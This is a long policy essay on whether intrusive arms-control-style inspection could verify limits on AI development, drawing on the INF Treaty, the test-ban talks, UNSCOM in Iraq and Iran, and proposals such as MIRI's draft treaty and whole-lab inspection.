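The bigger failure at Chamberlain is that the hosts used every protection in the procedure but neglected the accompanying duty to offer other proof about the high-security area. A test limited to the listed chemicals would have shown whether the drums contained any of them, without revealing a commercial recipe. Testing the treatment plant's outflow could not show this, because the contents of the drums might never have passed through the plant. Still, the inspectors could report each refusal, and other governments could draw their own conclusions.

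British officials who ran trial inspections at their own government's sites told the workshop that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. They had also learned that secrecy can backfire. In one exercise, the hosts confined the accusing country's observer to a small room, and he called a press conference to say they were hiding something.

The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) describes a December 2010 exercise in which British and Norwegian experts tested an inspection with an unhelpful host. Norwegians inspected a mock warhead store at a British nuclear weapons site, and the planners told the British hosts to put security first and volunteer little. The hosts refused to release maps and supplied and operated all the equipment. They admitted four inspectors at a time for 75 minutes, much of which the inspectors spent changing into protective clothing. Security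 staff kept the inspectors' notepads and gave them photocopies of cleared pages.

The inspectors wanted to test seals on a weapon container, but the hosts had to supply them. The two sides agreed that the inspectors would pick two sets at random, take one away to dismantle and analyse, and let the hosts attach the other. This was a sensible way for two distrustful sides to share equipment, although both lost sight of the second set on its way to the container. The experts concluded that a cooperative host would have given inspectors more confidence. Managed access can protect secrets from almost any inspector, but inspectors will get convincing answers only if the host wants to provide them.

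### Who inspects whom

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University in 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analyzed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international institution supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. One reason is that mutual visits become impractical when a treaty has many members. The 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, form more than 18,000 pairs. Another reason is that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

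Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other did. Examples of remote monitoring are the IAEA's cameras and the test-ban treaty's network of 337 facilities. Two-party treaties relied more on each country's own satellites and other surveillance. All ten clauses in the data that protect such surveillance from interference, and all seven that forbid concealment, come from two-party treaties.

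Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw on this to propose a new inspectorate for AI. It would continuously monitor indicators such as chip exports and electricity use, and visit sites where something looks wrong. They acknowledge that AI differs from most of what these treaties cover. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, the technology may change within months, and AI companies pay senior engineers several times what an inspector earns.

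Counts like these show what governments were willing to write into treaties, but they are almost no help in judging legitimacy. A clause that the inspected side welcomed counts the same as one it accepted under pressure. The counts also leave out treaties that collapsed in negotiation because the inspections were unacceptable. The data can't show whether remote monitoring makes institutions more acceptable or whether institutions simply get the jobs that suit cameras, such as watching stores of nuclear material. Because these are agreements between governments, the data don't cover the people who work at the inspected sites or live nearby.

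### The inspections nobody requests

A database can also include a power that governments never use. There is still no public record of a government requesting a challenge inspection, even though a government needs only a "concern" about a violation to request one, and three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council must vote to block it.

The threat of a challenge inspection may deter some countries, but it did not deter Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had dropped the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Other governments had plenty of grounds to request a challenge inspection but chose other kinds of investigation.

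Tucker gives several reasons for such reluctance. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence, and the accused country could retaliate with a request of its own. The inspectors might also find nothing, which would embarrass the accuser and make the procedure look weak. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but had not asked for an inspection, and some officials already worried that the power to request one would lose credibility if it went unused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector, such as Syria, which Russia protected.

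The INF Treaty's short-notice visits gave the host even less warning than a challenge inspection would, but they came out of a fixed quota, so neither side had to accuse the other to request one. Both sides used their full quotas for the first six years. Challenge inspections are also mutual, since any member can request one, but each request is a public accusation.

For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Governments would still have to agree on which patterns were suspicious, and a company with an innocent explanation might resent the visit as much as if a rival had asked for it. A quota of visits avoids disputes over what is suspicious because no visit needs a justification, but it also limits how much inspectors can see. In the last five years of inspections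 under the INF Treaty, each side was allowed ten short-notice visits a year, which is few for finding something the other side is determined to hide.

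## The case for inspection as strong as the danger, and the effect of cheaper computing

A few hidden missiles would have mattered little under the INF Treaty, because each side had thousands of other warheads. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone want far more certainty that no one is cheating, because they believe one secret project could be fatal. They also expect the public to accept whatever inspection is necessary if it sees the danger.

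The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has drafted a treaty on these lines. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with anything like present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building it, for decades if necessary. These are the main rules:

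- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need permission. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve each run in writing, and the developer must let officials see its code and data.
- Anyone with more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, must keep them in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
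- A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of an order for a challenge inspection, and can face up to 20 of these a year.
- Governments must restrict research that would make powerful AI cheaper to train.

Inspectors are partly a substitute for unfinished verification technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical access could often do the same job. Chips that report their own location have to resist tampering by a government, but inspectors can count the chips in person and install cameras.

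Some American industries have had permanent on-site inspectors for decades. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal meat inspectors on site. But these inspectors work for a government that the plants' owners can vote against, and none of them reports to the Chinese government.

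Although the draft treaty is meant to catch everything, it would let either the United States or China veto a challenge inspection of itself. Those two countries are the initial members of its executive council, which can order such an inspection only by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention is tougher, since three-quarters of its council must vote to stop an inspection. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the monitors already in the data centres, each country's spies, and whistleblowers, who would get asylum for themselves and their families.

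### Inspectors inside the laboratory

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposes a more intrusive approach called "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip activity, but could not change anything. They could also question employees and examine the hardware.

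According to the commentary, this kind of inspection would be easy to set up because AI companies already watch themselves closely. Most record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log the jobs that run on their chips. Inspectors would get the same access as a company's head of security and could use AI to search the records for anything suspicious.

That much access would let inspectors enforce rules that they couldn't enforce just by counting chips. They could examine the jobs using the most compute and check whether AI systems were designing their own successors. They could also see whether a company was further training a finished model for hacking or for medical diagnosis, and allow only the second. To find secret projects elsewhere, governments would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips companies had declared, then check satellite images and electricity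 use.

Arms control is a weaker precedent for whole-lab inspection than the commentary suggests. It argues that if inspectors could count nuclear warheads in Siberia and North Dakota, they can check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. But arms control inspectors had much narrower rights, and those at Votkinsk never got past the factory fence. Whole-lab inspectors would read what engineers wrote to each other, which is much closer to the prying that the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants expected people to hate.

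Some of the people subject to intrusive inspection might agree to it. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. But they did not ask for inspections in which Chinese officials read their messages, and engineers who would accept that in an emergency might no longer accept it in the tenth year.

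### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, the philosopher whom Thierer was answering, made the most general case for strong checks in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argues that we were lucky that a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed all the glass and metal from the world. The threat of punishment would not have been enough either, because a few people would destroy a city whatever happened to them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, or over 8,000 people today.

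The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
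3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

If the dangerous technology is cheap and its ingredients are widely available, the remaining defence is to watch everybody. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output.

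Bostrom does not recommend building the surveillance system. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance until late in the paper, where he acknowledges that it could protect despots and make everyone else timid. A world government strong enough to enforce such a system might also be impossible to remove.

He expects that after bombs had destroyed a few great cities, people would strongly support even a policy that locked up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such evidence, he writes, the will to act "may never materialize". Yet in some of his scenarios, the surveillance has to be in place before anyone invents the technology, and so before any such disaster. His argument therefore shows why strong checks might be necessary better than it shows that people would accept them in time. Superintelligence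 as MIRI imagines it is an especially hard case because the first unmistakable disaster might also be the last, so the public would have to be persuaded by argument or by smaller accidents.

### Whether fear sustains consent

In March 1958, pollsters asked people in six countries whether they favoured a worldwide organisation that would make sure "by regular inspection" that no country made nuclear bombs or missiles. They also asked whether everyone should have a duty to report secret weapons-making, and whether respondents would personally report it in their own country. The sociologist William Evan designed the poll for *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), a study of whether inspectors could enforce a ban on making these weapons.

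| Country | Favoured inspection | Favoured a duty to report | Would report it themselves | Rank by share "very worried" about nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 91% | 80% | 83% | 1 |
| India | 78% | 71% | 63% | 2 |
| France | 85% | 74% | 63% | 3 |
| West Germany | 92% | 86% | 73% | 4 |
| Great Britain | 72% | 54% | 50% | 5 |
| United States | 70% | 73% | 80% | 6 |

In the United States, support rose as the questions became more personal, although Evan had expected it to fall. Americans who opposed the inspection body often said that the Russians could not be trusted, while those who would report a violation tended to say that people should obey the law.

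The poll supports the idea that fear produces consent. In all six countries, people who worried more about nuclear war were more willing to report violations. This also suggests that support would fall if people stopped worrying, but the poll could not test that because interviewing lasted only one week in most countries and about two in Japan.

Evan noted other limits. The samples ranged from 1,610 people in the United States to 200 in Japan, where 43% of those interviewed were college graduates. Only 61 of the 250 Indians were women. Nobody polled people in the Soviet Union or its allies. He also warned that people's opinions about such an unfamiliar proposal might not predict what they would do.

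The pollsters also described a much milder form of inspection than Melman proposed. He wanted inspectors to have "unrestricted access to places and to people", and his staffing estimates for the United States alone total 15,000 to 31,000 field inspectors. The pollsters mentioned only regular inspection. They did not ask respondents whether a foreign inspector could enter their workplace or question them, or how many years they would accept inspection.

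Public support was not enough to get governments to agree on inspection, either. Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests opened in Geneva that October. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal and needed no inspectors.

American polls in 2026 found widespread worry about AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) also said AI was developing too fast in a poll that YouGov (2026) ran at the end of May.

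AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten also think the government should make keeping AI under human control a priority. There is much less agreement on who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress, while few chose the president. An inspectorate answerable to the US and Chinese governments would start without an obvious base of public support.

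The reported questions in these polls do not cover foreign inspectors in American laboratories, officials who track researchers' jobs, or a limit on how many chips a person can own. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might favour all of these measures or none. The 1958 poll did ask about inspection, and its results are a reason not to read too much into general worry. Among respondents from the six nations, Americans were the least likely to be very worried but among the most willing to report a violation.

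### A threshold that has to fall

Even if the public accepts strong inspection of the largest AI projects, a regime meant to keep one dangerous capability out of reach will have to inspect more people each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations to train today. One chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, would need nearly 8,000 years. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips.

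If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold every year, after ten years it will have fallen by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. The job would then take 4.2 million seconds of chip time, so one such chip could finish it in about seven weeks. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate.

| Years from now | Needs fall 3 times a year | Needs fall 2 times a year | Needs fall 1.5 times a year |
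|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 chips | 29,000 chips | 29,000 chips |
| 2 | 3,200 chips | 7,200 chips | 12,900 chips |
| 5 | 120 chips | 900 chips | 3,800 chips |
| 10 | 1 chip for 49 days | 28 chips | 500 chips |
| 15 | 1 chip for 5 hours | 1 chip for 88 days | 66 chips |

Except where the table gives another time, the chips run for 100 days. The chips themselves get no faster, although in practice they would.

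Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 analysis of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho's team estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the ends of that range, the compute needed falls by a factor of 5.3 or 1.8 a year, and over ten years the two rates differ by a factor of more than 40,000. The analysis measured performance by how well models predict text, which may not track the ability to do something dangerous.

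Later experiments suggest that progress may be slower for small training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the historical gain came from methods that help large runs far more than small ones. If so, the last steps from a few hundred chips to a single one could take much longer than the table's left-hand column implies. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. AI systems that do AI research could also speed up progress.

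The fewer chips a project uses, the harder it is to find. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the threefold rate, the project in the example would drop below 10,000 chips after one year, below 1,000 early in the fourth year and below 100 early in the sixth. If the number of chips needed only halved each year, the project would take a little over eight years to drop below 100.

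Cheaper computing would also mean that fewer people knew about a secret project. Melman hoped that ordinary citizens would report secret weapons projects, which needed so many workers that somebody was likely to talk. A cluster of 29,000 chips needs builders, electricians, engineers and a great deal of electricity. If a project needed only one chip, at roughly $30,000 in 2025 prices, the chip's owner could be the only person who knew.

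Cheaper computing would also change the politics of inspection. At first, inspectors would visit a few very rich companies, which the public may be happy to see inspected. A few years later they would need to visit universities and medium-sized businesses, and eventually anybody with a good computer, none of whom were part of the original bargain. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that a government determined to stop the spread of AI would need ever more power, and with the threshold falling, that could happen quickly.

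In MIRI's own proposal, Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10^24 operations partly to leave a margin below DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24. If the computing needed for a given result falls to a third each year, one year of progress would use up that margin. They also calculate that someone with 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. After two more years of progress, the same chips could achieve an equivalent result in under three months. The draft therefore lets officials lower the thresholds immediately, though the changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. But Scher and colleagues do not want to lower the thresholds far enough to cover consumer computers, because they doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

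### Buying time instead of holding a line

Inspectors could give up the fixed aim and keep watching only the largest projects, find out what the newest models can do, and warn everyone else. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that companies with the most chips will usually reach a new capability years before anyone else can afford it. In the example, a capability that first appears on 29,000 chips would take about nine years to reach a single chip running for 100 days if the computing needed fell threefold each year, and about fifteen if it halved each year. That would leave time for the resilience measures that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favour, such as fixing software flaws and screening DNA orders.

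The political advantage is considerable because the number of inspected companies could stay small. The threshold might even rise as defences improve. AI Frontiers makes a related case for a slowdown. It argues that a slowdown could last many years under whole-lab inspection, while companies worked on making their models harder to misuse and less likely to escape human control, and governments could also develop better ways to verify the limits.

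However, the plan works only if a defence is possible and defenders use the time. Scher and colleagues think some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, will favour attackers too strongly. Even where defence eventually wins, they think there may be a dangerous period before it catches up. They would also say that superintelligence itself would leave nobody to warn.

Watching large projects also conflicts with banning them. If inspectors let the largest companies go ahead, those companies can discover a dangerous capability early and help others prepare for it. A ban prevents that early discovery, while cheaper methods continue to bring the capability closer to everyone else. The leaders' head start shrinks each year the ban lasts, unless something also slows the search for cheaper methods.

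### Limits on research and chip production

MIRI proposes slowing the research itself, through a draft treaty that would restrict work on more efficient training methods, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from publishing, teaching or funding any research that the treaty's officials classed as prohibited. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

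If such limits cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the project in the example would take about 18 years to shrink to 16 chips, instead of about seven. Inspectors could keep looking for data centres for another decade before they had to look for individuals.

But to check the research limits, American and Chinese officials would interview scientists, monitor where former AI researchers worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. However, the top conferences attract some 70,000 people, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. A ban that began with the 5,000 could easily spread to many of the others, because people outside the big companies can also have good ideas.

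American law has a precedent. Since 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons has counted as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb worked. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech. The rule has lasted 80 years, which is some evidence that people will tolerate secrecy about a frightening technology. But few people need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb for their ordinary work, while the methods that make AI cheaper are useful to almost everyone who builds AI systems.

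Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that officials could abuse the power to track researchers. They argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse for liberty, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the technology. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness about their use and joint international control as safeguards. This comparison will persuade people who already expect superintelligence soon, but a scientist who doubts that it is coming soon would see only the loss of the right to publish.

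Limits on chip production would intrude on far fewer people. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. Inspectors could watch these factories without reading any scientist's messages. The draft treaty would let the council cap yearly production, and Scher and colleagues discuss a complete halt to new AI chips. If governments destroyed both the existing chips and the factories, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild.

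Limits on chip production would leave everyone with less computing, including hospitals and scientists who had nothing to do with the danger. The limits would also have to cover more kinds of chips if research continued. Once an ordinary gaming computer could train the dangerous model, governments would have to restrict gaming chips too, or accept that the limit no longer worked.

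## Whether inspection exposes secrets to rivals

Inspectors with enough access to find a small secret project will also see much else. In 1951 the CIA studied a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to count and check each other's forces. It concluded that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons, but would also mean more "sensitive disclosures by the US".

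Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this dilemma is the main reason governments so seldom agree to limit their weapons. They say fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a government could dispel it by letting the other side look wherever it liked. In their view, governments refuse because the other side might use what it saw against them.

### Two limits that have to overlap

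Coe and Vaynman model a country that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. An agreement between them has to meet two requirements.

- **Transparency.** The chance of detection must be high enough that cheating does not pay.
- **Security.** The checks must not reveal so much that the rival would do better by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement.

An inspected country must reveal enough to show that it is complying, without revealing so much that it endangers its own security. If showing compliance requires revealing more than is safe, no inspection agreement will work.

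In a simplified example with invented numbers, the inspected country gains 30 points if it arms undetected and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth 30(1 − p) − 20p on average, which falls to zero when p is 0.6. Inspectors therefore need at least a 60% chance of catching the country to remove its expected gain from cheating.

Suppose also that, before it learns anything from inspections, the rival values the agreement 15 points more than an attack. Inspections give it information worth 2 points in a war for every ten percentage points of detection they provide. The rival will then keep the agreement until detection reaches 75%, so any detection rate from 60% to 75% suits both countries. Small changes in these values can create or eliminate that overlap.

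| Situation | Detection needed | Most the inspected country can safely allow | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few other secrets near the banned weapons | 60% | 75% | Yes |
| More secrets nearby, so ten percentage points reveal 3 points of information | 60% | 50% | No |
| The same secrets, but satellites alone give a 30% chance of detection | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| Few other secrets, but successful cheating gains 80 points | 80% | 75% | No |

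Satellites help because the inspected country gives up secrets only for the detection that inspections add.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that if inspectors could learn only whether a country was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the country could let inspectors look everywhere. But in their model each government acts as a single person, inspectors never raise false alarms, and companies and voters play no part.

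### Battleships, bombers and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how few munitions it had. The minister in charge of the navy called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials worried that if France learned of the shortage, it would stop trusting their promise of protection.

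Coe and Vaynman use the INF Treaty as an example of negotiators easing the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The final treaty gave inspectors much less access, and at Votkinsk it kept them outside the factory. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspection, after concluding that their generals opposed it more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet military strength.

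This suggests that officials may complain of espionage when they mostly fear embarrassment, so it is hard to judge from their statements how severe the trade-off was. The rivalries that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they are only a few cases that the two scholars selected themselves.

They also argue that domestic disputes over verification mostly result from the trade-off, since without it a government could satisfy its most suspicious politicians by agreeing to more inspection. Panda, by contrast, treats domestic politics as a separate obstacle. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role, arguing in her 2026 book that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

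### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks deadlocked over inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union, and would accept Soviet inspectors in return. It asked for between 12 and 20 visits a year, then eight to ten, before settling on seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three.

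Khrushchev made his offer believing that an American ambassador had suggested two to four inspections, but Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number the ambassador had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions against inspectors spying on their way to a site, and admitted that he did not fully understand why inspections were so difficult for Khrushchev. Khrushchev answered that he thought inspection unnecessary and had agreed to a few visits only to get a treaty.

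Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, had already suggested a reason in July 1962, after five hours of talks with Khrushchev. In a message that appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he wrote that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but that it was probably more important that "he wants to conceal his relative weakness". Britain had refused inspections between the wars for a similar reason.

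In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven inspections a year "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), raised the idea of spreading a quota over several years. A newspaper report from that month, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the Western offer at about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. But Khrushchev also wanted to fix the number before discussing procedures, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to settle most of the procedures first. The three leaders had not resolved this dispute when they settled for a partial ban that August.

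No number of inspections satisfied both sides, but it is hard to believe that four more visits a year would have revealed far more about Soviet missiles than the first three. Seven would not have given the Americans much certainty either. Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who picked sites at random would have a 6% chance of finding it with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. They would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, and even a small risk of being caught might deter a cheat. But neither three nor seven marks an obvious technical limit. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, treats both as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Fear of spying explains Khrushchev's wish for few inspections better than his refusal to allow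 more than three.

### The UN inspectors in Iraq

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check that Iraq complied, while the IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq had to declare everything, and inspectors could visit any site and question anyone.

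A UN panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim later reviewed the results of the inspections in Iraq. *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, From the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reports that UNSCOM accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported. UNSCOM also supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, some of them unfilled, and over 600 tonnes of chemical agents. The IAEA saw no sign that Iraq had nuclear weapons or could still make the material for them. The panel concluded that "the bulk" of the banned programmes had gone, but that serious gaps remained, especially on biological weapons.

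Iraq had made the inspectors' work much harder than necessary. In 1991 it secretly destroyed large numbers of its own weapons, so inspectors later had to work out from fragments what had existed. It also hid other weapons and documents. After Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a senior official in the weapons programmes, fled the country in August 1995, Iraq gave UNSCOM a large collection of papers. They showed that Iraq had "very substantially misled" the inspectors for four years, according to UNSCOM's account in Türk and van Walsum's *Letter Dated 27 January 1999 From the Permanent Representatives* (1999). In July 1998 inspectors found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, but Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector.

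The worst disputes concerned sites that Iraq said were vital to its security.

- **June 1996.** Iraq turned inspectors away despite a Security Council demand for immediate access. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, flew to Baghdad and set special procedures for "sensitive sites", according to the chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM*.
- **January 1998.** Iraq stopped a team led by Scott Ritter, a former US marine, and called him a spy, as Reuters' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998) records.
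- **February 1998.** Iraq had declared eight presidential sites off-limits. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad and negotiated an agreement under which diplomats would accompany the inspectors there.
- **August to December 1998.** Iraq banned inspections on 5 August and monitoring on 31 October. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

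Iraq's suspicions about spying were partly right. In January 1999, *The Washington Post* described one operation in an article that Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* From 1996, with Ekeus's approval, inspectors carried radio scanners and recorded coded Iraqi messages. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded them to learn how Iraq hid its weapons. But the forces that hid the weapons also protected Saddam, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs. Ekeus told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking the weapons might also help someone track Saddam.

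In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping and installed automatic equipment that sent the signals to the NSA. American officials shared what they considered relevant with UNSCOM's new head, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest. They said the material they kept had been of little use against Saddam's government. But *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that it had helped choose targets for the December strikes, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

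A second operation had even less to do with disarmament. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarised a *Washington Post* report that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Ekeus, Butler and Annan all denied knowing about it, and the White House would not comment directly.

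The spying did damage, but it can't explain Iraq's earliest obstruction. Iraq acknowledged that it had decided in 1991 to hold back weapons, five years before inspectors started recording its radio traffic. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections to protect Saddam, not because it had something to hide. That is too generous to Iraq for the years before 1995, when it was hiding a biological weapons programme.

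Their explanation fits the later years better. American investigators found after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had no banned weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discussed whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places such as Saddam's palaces and the offices of his security service. This pattern alone would fit hidden weapons equally well, because the same service had previously hidden weapons.

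Newspapers revealed the eavesdropping only after the inspectors had gone, so the publicity did not end the inspections, but it made it very difficult for UNSCOM to return. Russia called for the organisation's abolition, and Butler, already criticised in the Security Council, announced that he would not seek another term.

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its experts and paid them. UNMOVIC's staff were UN employees, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*. The Amorim panel had recommended this, and had also wanted intelligence to flow "one-way only", according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, so that governments could give inspectors tips but would get no secrets in return.

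Iraq did not admit the new inspectors until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, and the United States invaded in March 2003 anyway. Nobody learned whether independent staff could have kept Iraq's consent without the threat of war.

### Iran after the June 2025 strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations to the agency. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Iranian officials said that the agency's critical report had given the attackers a pretext. Iranian media also claimed that the agency had passed the names of nuclear scientists to Israel, which no independent evidence has confirmed. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, replied that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. In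 early July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation, and the inspectors left. A September agreement to bring them back collapsed that autumn, after UN sanctions on Iran returned.

The second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit nuclear sites again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By September, Iran was calling the demand for normal inspections while it was under attack "irrational", the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV reported in *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026).

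*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in November Iran told the UN nuclear agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect what it knew. The agency answered that it could resume work at short notice and suggested "technical and gradual measures".

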